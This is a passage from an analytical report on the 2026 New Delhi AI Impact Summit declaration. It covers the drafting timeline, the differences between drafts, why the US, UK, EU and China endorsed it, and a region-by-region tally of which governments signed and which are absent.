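There is no public sign that the charter has led to a transfer of computing power or data. Ravindran mentioned a proposed "AI diffusion roadmap" that would help determine how countries should work together. He may have meant the charter or a plan for carrying it out, but he did not elaborate.

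### The reskilling principles and the workforce playbook

The full title of the reskilling principles is the Voluntary Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI. The workforce playbook appears to be the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook, which, according to CPPR, the working group produced with the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO).

The playbook's title is more informative than the declaration's description of it, because "equitable transitions" implies concern for workers who might lose out, while "workforce development" could mean only training. The ILO's involvement also makes the playbook more likely to be used, since the agency already advises labour ministries and can distribute it without a new organisation.

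Governments can endorse the principles but cannot sign up to the playbook. Kulkarni says the two documents give governments "actionable frameworks" for managing changes in work. His article, from early April, does not name a government that has acted on them, which is unsurprising because a labour ministry would need more than six weeks to redesign its training courses. No public evidence shows whether any of the 24 endorsers has acted on them since.

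### The principles and playbook on resilient AI

India and France led the working group that produced the principles on resilient AI. The principles promote systems that use resources carefully, and they support developing measures of AI's efficiency, especially in its use of energy and water, as Singh and colleagues explain. The accompanying playbook sets out strategies for sustainable, resource-efficient AI systems, according to Kulkarni.

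The attention to water is useful because the declaration refers only to "natural resources". Singh and colleagues estimate that a data centre uses about 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, the one-gigawatt centre that Tata Consultancy Services announced with OpenAI would use about 25.5 billion litres a year. Agreed measures would let a city compare that figure with those for other designs before approving the project.

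India will be an early test of the principles, which it endorsed. Many of its data centres are already in cities that are short of water, and Singh and colleagues expect the industry's annual water consumption to rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. They regard the principles as an international commitment that India should build into its policies, and they criticise its lack of binding sustainability rules for data centres. The criticism is fair, but the principles are too weak to support much of it, because they are voluntary and encourage measurement without requiring limits.

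The subject led to at least one further project, the Resilient AI Challenge. NeGD reported in March that India had launched it with partners including France and UNESCO to encourage AI that needs fewer resources. The agency did not say how many teams had entered or what the winners would receive.

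## How was the text agreed, and why did the United States and Britain accept it?

By 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met in New Delhi, the declaration's wording was final except for a few slips of grammar and spelling. India later delayed publication by a day to collect more endorsements. The United States and Britain both endorsed it, although they had refused the Paris statement a year earlier. The American decision is fairly easy to understand, because the New Delhi text left out most of what the Trump administration had reportedly disliked in the Paris one. Britain's decision is harder to explain, since its objections to the Paris statement apply at least as well to the New Delhi Declaration.

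### The timetable

Drafting started in the summit's seven working groups, which prepared the charter, the principles and the other documents that the declaration refers to. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes a preparatory event whose organisers hoped to influence the groups' "zero drafts", rough first versions for other people to react to.

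Most of the public evidence about the declaration itself comes from the EU, whose approval procedure left a record of each step.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The Council's secretariat circulates the Commission's notice that it intends to discuss a declaration |
| 22 January | The working party on telecommunications, made up of officials from the member states, is due to consider the notice |
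| 10 February | The secretariat sends the working party a revised draft |
| 12–13 February | The secretariat prepares the request for approval and sends governments the text |
| 18 February | The member states' representatives in Brussels approve the request |
| 19 February | The leaders meet in New Delhi |
| 20 February | The Commission announces that it will endorse the declaration, and India postpones publication |
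| 21 February | India publishes the declaration |

The EU handles such texts in two steps. The Commission first tells the governments that it wants to discuss a text, as it did in the January notice in the Austrian Parliament's register. It then asks them to approve the finished version, and the Council of the European Union labelled its February paper "2nd step".

On 18 February, the request reached the permanent representatives' committee, where member states' envoys prepare the Council's decisions. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) lists it as item 13. The committee approved it without discussion, along with other items, and chose a written vote for the final decision. That vote presumably went in favour, since the EU is on the list of endorsers.

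Preparations for the Paris summit had taken much longer. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission gave notice on 19 November 2024, and ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The working party discussed drafts at three meetings in January, and the final version took account of the governments' comments. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the written vote ended on 6 February 2025 with every government in favour.

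That was eleven weeks from notice to approval, compared with about five for New Delhi. European governments therefore had less time to influence the Indian text, although they also had less to argue about because it contained so few promises.

### What changed after 10 February

Except for the layout of the title, the table lists every difference between the draft in the Council of the European Union's paper of 10 February and the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

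| Draft of 10 February | Published declaration |
|---|---|
| "participants from (number) countries" | "participants from countries" |
| "centered around" | "centred around" |
| "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| "institutions in order to" | "institutions, in order to" |
| "Endorsing countries", followed by A, B and C | "Endorsing countries/international organizations", followed by the names |

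None of these changes affects what the endorsers accept. Leaving out the number of countries meant that India did not have to amend the opening of the declaration each time another government joined.

The copy that the Council of the European Union sent out for approval on 13 February still had the errors "complimentarily" and "work to fostering", so someone corrected the English later. If a government asked for a substantive change in the last week, it did not get one. The speeches in New Delhi therefore did not affect the wording. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke ten days after the revised draft had reached EU governments.

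### Traces of an earlier draft

The secretariat called the 10 February draft "revised", so there must have been at least one earlier version. It is not public, but there are some clues to what it contained.

Bertuzzi reported on 17 February that the EU had at first been uneasy about "implied commitments in the draft declaration". The revised draft implies so few commitments that the EU was more likely objecting to a firmer version.

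DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis from an international consultancy, says that negotiators renamed the "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons" and that the final text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's address. It concludes that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but does not say who applied the pressure.

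The renaming is well supported. Organisers were still using the old name at an event in Madras on 11 December 2025, and the draft of 10 February used the new one, so the name changed between those dates. The evidence that "inclusivity" was removed is weaker, because its absence from the final version does not prove that it was in an earlier one. But the change from "Inclusion" to "Access" in the heading on social empowerment suggests that somebody preferred to avoid the word.

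The draft's only two clear errors of English, "work to fostering" and "complimentarily", are in the same sentence of the preamble. The EU and governments worried about their independence would have been most likely to want that sentence changed, because it covers existing initiatives and national sovereignty. Several people may have edited it in a hurry, though one careless typist could also have made both errors.

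Lokendra Sharma, an analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that agreement among 89 parties "invariably led" to broad and generic language. Sharma inferred this from the result, not from an account of the talks. It could still be right if India wrote the text from the start so that almost any government could accept it, but the 89 governments cannot each have removed something, because many of them joined after the wording was final.

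### The EU's reservations

The EU was worried about duplicating the UN's work as well as about the implied commitments. Bertuzzi expected it to sign the declaration to avoid tensions with "a key trade partner", but not to back the new initiatives. DGA Group later wrote that the EU had endorsed the declaration while "reportedly withholding support for specific deliverables".

The titles of the EU's papers are consistent with this. In January, the Commission gave notice that it might discuss a declaration "and possible related documents". The February request for approval covered only the declaration. The request may have omitted the related documents because the EU had decided against them, or because they needed no decision in Brussels.

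The declaration's wording made such a position possible, because an endorser only takes note of most of the initiatives. For the Trusted AI Commons, the endorser recognises "the development of" a voluntary platform. If India later asked the EU to help pay for the platform's secretariat, the EU could reply that it had recognised that India and others were building the platform, but had never offered to contribute.

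The EU as a whole was reserved about India's initiatives, but its member states could still join them on their own. France and the Netherlands, for example, each helped lead a working group.

The European Commission did not mention these concerns in public. It said that by endorsing the declaration, the EU reaffirmed its commitment to its partnership with India, AI innovation, international cooperation and "strengthening global AI governance". Of these reasons, the partnership with India is the closest to Bertuzzi's account. While in India, Virkkunen, the commissioner who endorsed the text, also launched an office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers. Publicly refusing to endorse the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward.

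### The delay from 20 to 21 February

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, explained the delay at a briefing on Friday 20 February. Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) has a rough transcript.

Vaishnaw openly wanted a record number of signatories. He compared the declaration's total with the Paris statement's 60 or so, and expected the number to keep rising because many ministers were still in the city and talking to his team. Given the size of the summit, he thought it "natural to set a number so that the record is always here".

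The outcome supports this explanation, because the number of endorsers rose from over 70 to 88 in a day without any change to the text. When the declaration came out late on Saturday, Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

India may also have been waiting for a particular government. Vaishnaw denied this in advance, saying that "all the major countries have already signed" and that journalists need not speculate about who had not. But he declined to name any country that had signed, so nobody could check his claim. If an important government was still hesitating on Friday, India did not persuade it by changing the text.

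The secrecy about the contents was less effective. Journalists asked Vaishnaw what the declaration broadly said, which points had been hardest to agree on, and whether governments had agreed on what counts as high-risk AI. He told them they would see when the text came out. The magazine Time could report little beyond one sentence that the Commission had quoted in its press release. But later that evening, MLex published the draft the EU was considering and summarised it in *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026). Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that on Saturday afternoon the official version was still missing and AFP was asking the organisers and the IT ministry why.

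### The refusals in Paris

India had good reason to care about who signed. It had co-hosted the Paris summit with France in February 2025, where China signed the declaration but the United States and Britain did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

When the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, Vice President Vance warned in a speech there that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry. He made a general argument about policy and did not say which sentences the United States could not accept.

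The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, gives a more detailed account in *The Paris Summit*. It says the American delegation objected to references to existential risk from AI, AI's environmental impact and a role for the UN. The final Paris statement did discuss sustainability and support the UN's work on AI governance, but it contained nothing about existential risk, so that objection cannot explain why the Americans refused it. Either they were objecting to an earlier draft, or the think tank's account is inaccurate on this point.

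Britain gave a more direct explanation. A government spokesperson said at the time that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. This was close to the opposite of the American complaint, which was that governments were interfering too much with AI.

### Did the New Delhi wording meet the objections?

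| Objection to the Paris statement | Who raised it | Nearest wording in the New Delhi text | Did the text meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation | United States, in Vance's speech | "industry-led voluntary measures"; policy frameworks that "enable innovation" | Yes |
| References to existential risk | United States, according to the European Policy Centre | None | Yes, but so did the final Paris statement |
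| References to environmental impact | United States, according to the European Policy Centre | AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources | Partly |
| A role for the UN | United States, according to the European Policy Centre | "existing international and other initiatives" | Yes |
| Too little practical clarity on global governance | Britain, in its public explanation | None | No |
| Too little on national security | Britain, in its public explanation | "the importance of security in AI systems" | Hardly |

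For the United States, the only doubtful case is the environment. The declaration still acknowledges AI's demands on energy and natural resources, but American officials did not object to that. Kratsios himself spoke of the "enormous energy and material demands" of AI infrastructure in his New Delhi speech. He did object to "obsessions, such as climate or equity", which he said became excuses for bureaucracy, but the declaration uses neither word.

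Other parts of the speech closely resemble the declaration. Kratsios said that "policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest" were necessary to earn people's trust in AI. The declaration's part on security also links trust with "appropriate policy frameworks" that promote "the public interest". Kratsios wanted countries to keep their "national self-determination", and the declaration respects "national sovereignty". He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear", and the declaration does not mention that forum.

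These similarities may mean that American negotiators helped shape the text, or that a speechwriter had read it. They may also mean little, since officials everywhere use phrases such as "public interest". But they show that the United States could endorse the declaration without contradicting much of its own policy.

### Endorsing the text while rejecting global governance

On the evening of Kratsios's speech, a BBC journalist asked Vaishnaw whether the American rejection of global governance went against the purpose of the event. Vaishnaw was taking questions in batches and did not answer this one.

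Strictly speaking, the American position is consistent. Kratsios used "global governance" to mean bureaucracies and centralised control, and argued that rules for AI "must be local". The New Delhi Declaration creates no body and leaves laws to each state. The United States and India made a similar distinction in a bilateral declaration released the same day, promising a "global approach to AI" that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The Trump administration apparently did not mind governments agreeing on a common direction, as long as nobody could enforce it.

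In the same speech, Kratsios warned countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice national self-determination. This warning is harder to reconcile with the US endorsement. The declaration doesn't sacrifice self-determination, but it is a good example of a symbolic effort because it includes no duties, money or deadlines.

Kratsios did not explain why the United States joined this declaration. He did not mention it in his speech or in his interview with Ratna for Fox News about American AI policy. The explanations in circulation are therefore outsiders' inferences.

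Brookings suggests that the US endorsement may reveal "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. This reading fits the text well, but one endorsement is weak evidence of a general attitude, especially from an administration that has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations. The endorsement is also compatible with Amba Kak's complaint, quoted in Dawn, that the agenda suited the AI industry, since companies can easily accept a voluntary text.

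A simpler explanation is that endorsing the declaration let the United States please a new partner, India, while giving up almost nothing. On the same Friday, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that wants to secure the supply chains for chips and other parts of the AI industry. Kratsios told Ratna that India was a "tremendous addition".

The declaration also fits the United States' effort to sell its AI abroad. Kratsios described adoption as the main bottleneck for AI, said that developing countries lacked the money and technical skills to use it well, and announced loans, technical volunteers and other support for countries that buy American systems. An American official could read the declaration's passages on affordable access, training and wide adoption as a description of potential customers, while a poorer country might read them as support for building its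 own industry. Kratsios tried to appeal to poorer countries' hopes for their own industries too, with a programme to include foreign companies in American export packages.

On the day of Kratsios's speech, the Commission presented the EU's endorsement as a way of "strengthening global AI governance", which he rejected. The declaration does not use the word "governance", so it does not settle the disagreement.

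### Why Britain changed its mind

If Britain had applied its 2025 objections consistently, it would probably have refused again. The Paris statement at least referred to the UN processes through which governments meant to discuss AI governance, while the New Delhi text is less clear about this. The New Delhi text does have a heading on security, which is some improvement from Britain's point of view, but it covers the security of AI systems and does not discuss what AI could do to a country's defences.

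The wording therefore does not explain the British decision. Three possible explanations remain, all of them inferences.

Britain may have accepted a vague declaration because practical work on testing advanced models, which it cares about, could continue alongside it. It reportedly backed the Trusted AI Commons, which the United States did not, and its AI Security Institute was a partner in the OECD's search for tools to include in the Commons.

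Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the United States. Both countries refused the Paris statement on the same day, both endorsed the New Delhi text, and both belong to Pax Silica. Two summits are too few to prove a pattern, and Britain's stated reasons for refusing in 2025 differed from those of the United States. But with the United States on the list of endorsers, a British refusal would have been conspicuous.

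Finally, refusing would have offended India for little benefit. Britain had signed a trade agreement with India in July 2025. The EU, which also had doubts, reportedly endorsed the text to protect trade relations, and Britain may have had the same reason.

### China's endorsement

China sent few people to New Delhi. DGA Group contrasted the "relatively low level of Chinese participation" with the large American presence and interpreted the difference as a sign of growing rivalry. A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit.

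There is little public evidence of why China endorsed the declaration. It had already endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, so a refusal would have been more surprising. The New Delhi text also suits China in several ways. It includes respect for national sovereignty, a standard demand of Chinese diplomacy, and does not mention human rights. Its favourable remark about open-source applications helps Chinese companies, which the consultancy DGA Group says dominate the supply of open-source models. DGA Group expects these companies to find a receptive market in much of the Global South and thought their absence from the summit incongruous.

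China also accepted wording that it would probably have written differently. It has usually supported a central role for the UN in governing AI, which the declaration leaves out. The text twice endorses the "multistakeholder" approach, in which companies, researchers and civil society have a voice alongside governments. Sharma welcomed this as a principle from the early days of internet governance, but China has traditionally preferred to let governments lead.

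Neither point was likely to outweigh the disadvantage of refusing. If China had refused, it would have rejected a declaration about sharing AI with poorer countries that the United States, the other leading AI power, had endorsed. Endorsing it did not require a large delegation.

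## Who endorsed the declaration, and who is missing?

Ninety countries and two international organisations have endorsed the declaration, according to the list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs. They include the United States, China, Russia and every member of the EU and the G7. South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye, Malaysia, Pakistan and Argentina are not on the list. As far as anyone has reported, none of the missing governments has publicly refused to endorse the text or explained its absence.

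### Why reports give different numbers

The 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026 were 86 countries, the EU and IFAD (the UN's fund for agricultural development). Three days later, the Indian IT ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Bangladesh probably joined first, since the copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two.

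By 31 May, Colombia had become the 92nd endorser. On the ministry's list, Colombia and Costa Rica come after Croatia, out of alphabetical order, presumably because someone added them late. The exact date Colombia joined is not public. The Indian government's magazine still gave the total as 91 in its issue for the second half of March (New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026)), though it may have used an old figure. There are no reports of a 93rd endorser.

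Most of the figures in circulation are therefore correct for a particular date and way of counting.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 86 | Countries only, on 21 February |
| 88 | Countries and organisations, on 21 February |
| 89 | Either the total after Bangladesh joined, or countries only on 24 February |
| 90 | Countries only, by 31 May |
| 91 | Countries and organisations, on 24 February |
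| 92 | Countries and organisations, by 31 May |

Some reports miscount the endorsers. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) refers to "88 countries", which counts the EU and IFAD as countries. Global Government Forum lists 89 countries and the EU but leaves out IFAD. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM wrote that 89 nations and two organisations had signed on Saturday 21 February, when only 86 nations had.

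### The list by region

The table contains the full list. For comparison, the last two columns show how many countries from each region endorsed the Paris and Bletchley texts. The Middle East here includes Türkiye, which endorsed only the Bletchley text.

| Region | Countries that endorsed the New Delhi text | New Delhi | Paris | Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | 27 | 27 | 6 |
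| Rest of Europe | Albania, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Caucasus and Central Asia | Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle East | Iran, Israel, Oman, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| South Asia | Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal, Sri Lanka | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Japan, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 8 | 7 | 6 |
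| Pacific | Australia, Fiji, New Zealand | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| United States and Canada | Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |
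| **Total** | | **90** | **58** | **28** |

The 90 countries that endorsed the declaration are a little under half of the UN's 193 members. Thirty-four of the 90 had not endorsed any of the Bletchley text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement or the Paris text. Russia is the most powerful of these, and most of the others are developing countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Peru and Tanzania.

India did best at winning support from its neighbours and Latin America. Every South Asian country except Pakistan and Afghanistan endorsed the declaration, whereas India had been the region's only endorser in Paris. The number of endorsers from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from four to thirteen. EU members made up almost half of the countries on the Paris list and make up 30% of those on the New Delhi list.

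African countries make up 13% of the New Delhi list, barely more than their 12% of the Paris list, and more than three quarters of African states are still missing. This is the weakest part of the list for a summit that promised to give poorer countries a larger voice.

Nalwoga (2026), writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, counted 11 African endorsers, one fewer than the official list, and called the African endorsement "lukewarm". Nalwoga suggested that either India had not consulted Africans enough or the agenda did not match their priorities. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the text, which is mostly about access and skills. Lack of consultation is more plausible, but Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all helped to lead working groups.

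Nalwoga also says that many African governments lack the money to take part regularly in global policy meetings. Only two African leaders, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, attended the summit, though Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo sent ministers. A government can endorse a declaration without sending anyone, but someone in its foreign ministry has to read the text and get it approved, and a small ministry may have more urgent work.

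### Rivals on the same list

The endorsers include governments that agree on very little else. The United States endorsed the declaration, as did China and Cuba. Russia and Ukraine endorsed it while at war with each other, and Iran and Israel endorsed it after fighting a twelve-day war in June 2025.

Each of these governments told India that it accepted the text, which does not mean that they negotiated with each other or reached a compromise. The declaration does not mention weapons, surveillance, export controls or any particular country, so a government could endorse it without conceding anything to an enemy.

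All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are on the list of endorsers. The only G20 members missing from it are Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and the African Union. Vaishnaw said on 20 February that all the major countries had already signed, which was true only if "major" excluded the three missing countries.

South Africa is also the only BRICS member that did not endorse the declaration. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. India's Prime Minister's Office lists ten other countries as BRICS partners, a looser status. Four of them endorsed the declaration (Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan), and six did not (Belarus, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda and Vietnam). Five of the eleven members of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional association, endorsed it.

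### Why IFAD but no other UN agency?

IFAD, which lends money to poor countries for farming and rural development, is the only UN body on the list, and nobody has publicly explained why. The Indian government agency NeGD says delegations from 20 international organisations took part in the summit, so about 18 of them did not endorse its declaration. UNICEF, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization worked on projects connected with the summit but are not on the list.

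The larger agencies are most likely missing for procedural reasons. An international organisation belongs to its member states, and its staff may need their permission to endorse a political text in its name. The EU needed five weeks and a written vote to endorse the declaration. Working on a playbook or a technical challenge usually requires much less approval. The larger agencies' absence is therefore poor evidence that they disliked the text, and IFAD's endorsement is weak evidence of the UN's overall position.

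### Who endorsed an earlier text but not this one?

Most governments that endorsed one summit text have endorsed later ones. The New Delhi list includes 26 of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list and 51 of the 58 on the Paris list. Eight countries and one organisation endorsed at least one earlier text but are not on the New Delhi list.

| Missing from New Delhi | Earlier texts endorsed |
|---|---|
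| Nigeria | Bletchley, Seoul (ministers), Paris |
| Türkiye | Bletchley, Seoul (ministers) |
| South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, Djibouti, Monaco, the Holy See | Paris |
| African Union Commission | Paris |

Nigeria is the only country that endorsed the Bletchley text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris text but not the New Delhi one. Türkiye is also missing from the New Delhi list, but it had already dropped off in Paris.

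The African Union Commission is also missing. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) celebrated the New Delhi list and named the union among the endorsers in Paris, but did not mention that it had not endorsed again. The African Union has 55 member states, so its endorsement would have made up for much of the continent's limited representation.

### Were they invited, and did they come?

A country can be missing because India did not invite it, because it did not attend, because it attended but did not endorse, or because it refused. Some absences reflect a political decision, such as a minister attending, reading the text and refusing to endorse it, while others may only mean that an official forgot to answer an email.

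The public record is too incomplete to sort every country this way. India's state broadcaster reported that India had invited more than a hundred countries (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026)), but the government has not published the invitation list. Millennium Post reported that about 118 countries took part. If that is right and all 90 endorsers took part, about 28 countries attended without endorsing. The number is higher if some endorsers stayed away.

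"Took part" can also mean attendance by a president, an ambassador, a provincial official or possibly just a few researchers on a panel. The table shows what is known about the most notable absentees.

| Absentee | Attendance | Known reason for not endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Its digital minister spoke at the summit | None |
| Togo | A minister attended | None |
| Argentina | A provincial official spoke, and the ambassador praised the summit | None |
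| Ghana, Uganda | Sent delegates | None |
| Nigeria | Delegates with foundation support attended; government attendance unclear | None |
| South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam | Unclear | None |
| African Union | Unclear | None |
| Pakistan | Unclear, as is whether India invited it | None |
| Taiwan | Unclear, as is whether India invited it | China's sensitivities, in one newspaper's reading |

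No country belongs in the fourth category. The governments that stayed off the New Delhi list did so quietly, whereas the American and British refusals in Paris a year earlier were news around the world. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) mentioned both refusals in its headline.

### Malaysia and Argentina

Malaysia is the clearest case of a country that attended the summit without endorsing the declaration. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said Malaysia was honoured to be invited and called the summit a meaningful platform for inclusive and responsible AI, according to Malay Mail (2026). He also credited a recent visit by Modi with helping Malaysia's digital plans, so bad relations with India are unlikely to explain why Malaysia didn't endorse.

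On a ministerial panel in New Delhi about coordinating AI safety, Gobind argued that a one-size-fits-all approach to AI regulation would not work in Southeast Asia because the countries are at different stages of development, as reported in Twentytwo13's *Gobind* (2026). His argument is compatible with the declaration, which sets no common rules, and so is his proposal for a regional framework that countries could adopt in parts.

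The rank of a country's delegation does little to predict whether the country endorsed the declaration. Malaysia sent a minister but did not endorse it. Myanmar did endorse it, although *Myanmar Ambassador Attends India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that it sent its ambassador and a delegation of officials.

Many endorsers must have been in Myanmar's position. Before the summit, India expected 20 leaders and ministerial delegations from more than 45 other countries (High Commission of India, Colombo, *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). That makes about 65 countries, so roughly 25 of the 90 endorsers probably sent nobody of ministerial rank.

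Argentina also seemed friendly. On 17 February, its ambassador, Mariano Caucino, congratulated India on the summit and predicted more cooperation on AI (The Morung Express, *Argentina congratulates India on AI summit, sees scope for cooperation*, 2026). The same day, an innovation official from the province of Entre Ríos spoke at the summit about what emerging economies have in common (Lokmat Times, *Huge opportunity because of talent*, 2026). A provincial official cannot endorse anything for the national government, though an ambassador can usually pass on its decision. President Javier Milei's dislike of multilateral texts might explain Argentina's absence from the endorsers, but the Trump administration shares that dislike and still endorsed the declaration.

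### Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam

Nigeria's absence is probably the hardest to explain, given its part in the summit's preparations. Ogbaje reported for the News Agency of Nigeria (*India–AI Impact Summit 2026 to deepen Nigeria–India collaboration*) that India's High Commission had promoted the summit in Nigeria as a way to deepen cooperation between the two countries.

The philanthropic funders Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation supported Nigerian delegates who attended discussions and exhibitions at the event and held a breakfast meeting in New Delhi (MediacareerNG's *Nigeria Signals Strategic AI Ambition at Global Summit* (2026)). But these delegates could not endorse a declaration for their government, and Nalwoga does not mention a Nigerian minister among the Africans who came. If no senior official was in New Delhi when India was collecting names, Nigeria may simply have missed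 the deadline. It could have joined afterwards, as Colombia did, so an oversight would explain Nigeria's absence in February better than its continued absence since then.

South Africa later endorsed a text that was favourable to the summit. In September 2026, the BRICS leaders met in India and adopted a general declaration that is also called the New Delhi Declaration. It was unanimous, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), and it highlighted the February summit and called for wider access to AI resources (Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026)). South Africa therefore has no obvious objection to the summit or its main theme, but its government has given no public reason for staying off the list in February.

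Vietnam is similar. Embassy of India, Hanoi's *Conference on ‘Opportunities and Efforts of India and Vietnam in Digital Transformation* describes a conference where an Indian official briefed a Vietnamese audience on the summit's themes before it took place. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Vietnam and India Promote Strategic Cooperation in Digital Technology and Rare Earths* (2026) reports that Vietnam's science minister and Vaishnaw exchanged a memorandum on digital technology, including AI, in May 2026. This exchange, three months after the summit, makes it unlikely that Vietnam wanted to keep its distance from India on AI.

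*Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* (ITWeb Africa, 2026) reports that Ghanaian and Ugandan delegates in New Delhi called for stronger AI partnerships. Ghana and Uganda are also missing from the list of endorsers.

### Pakistan and Taiwan

The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* noted both absences. It called Pakistan's absence "significant" but gave no reason for it. India and Pakistan had fought a short conflict in May 2025, so it would be easy to understand if India had decided not to invite Pakistan or Pakistan had decided not to endorse the declaration, but there is no public evidence of either.

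The newspaper did offer an explanation for the absence of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It wrote that Taiwan "appeared to have been left out because of sensitivities of China", which works to keep Taiwan out of international forums. This is the newspaper's own interpretation, and it does not quote an official.

The reading is plausible. Taiwan is also missing from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris lists, and most governments, including India's, do not recognise it as a state. But Taiwan was absent from both Seoul declarations even though China endorsed neither, so host governments seem to leave Taiwan out even when China's endorsement does not depend on it. India therefore followed existing practice, whatever China may have said to it in private.

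### What does such a long list prove?

Indian officials and much of the press treated the number of endorsers as an achievement in itself. The statement that IANS quoted called it a "broad-based global consensus", and Millennium Post wrote of "growing convergence around responsible and inclusive AI governance". A long list is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because endorsing the text requires so little of the endorsers.

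Suppose India approaches 100 governments, of which 40 care strongly about access to AI and 60 are indifferent. If endorsing has no drawbacks, perhaps 38 of the keen governments and 48 of the indifferent ones will do it. Keen governments would then make up 44% of the 86 endorsers, barely more than their 40% share of the governments approached, so the list would give almost no indication of which governments care.

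Now suppose that each endorser must pay a million dollars a year into a fund for computing power. Perhaps 36 of the keen governments and 6 of the indifferent ones still join. Only 42 governments would be on this list, but 86% of them would be keen. Although it would look like a diplomatic failure next to the first list, it would be a much better guide to which governments care.

The figures are invented, but the summit's own documents show a similar drop. Its charter on spreading AI and its other voluntary texts are more specific than the declaration, and each drew between 20 and 25 endorsers, even though they don't require money either.

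The official list also doesn't show whether an endorser had reservations. According to CircleID's *AI*, a critical opinion piece, Brazil signed a text that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva "viewed with reservations". Readers can overestimate what the endorsers accepted. Research ICT Africa, for example, wrote that they had committed to formally adopting frameworks for "sovereign AI" and cross-border digital infrastructure, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

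Ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). They signed as partners in the American-led Pax Silica group, amid competition with China. Unlike endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, joining that group means taking a side. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Pax Silica never set out to include everyone.

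The length of the list is better evidence of India's diplomatic reach than of anything about AI policy. India got 90 governments, many of them small, to endorse the declaration, and none of the great powers wanted to be seen refusing. Thirty-four of the endorsers had never signed one of these summit declarations before. Research ICT Africa credits the summit with this "wider buy-in" from a more representative group, but points out that it produced no new coalition of middle powers, while the Paris summit launched a coalition on sustainable AI with 11 governments among its partners.

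## Has the declaration influenced what governments do?

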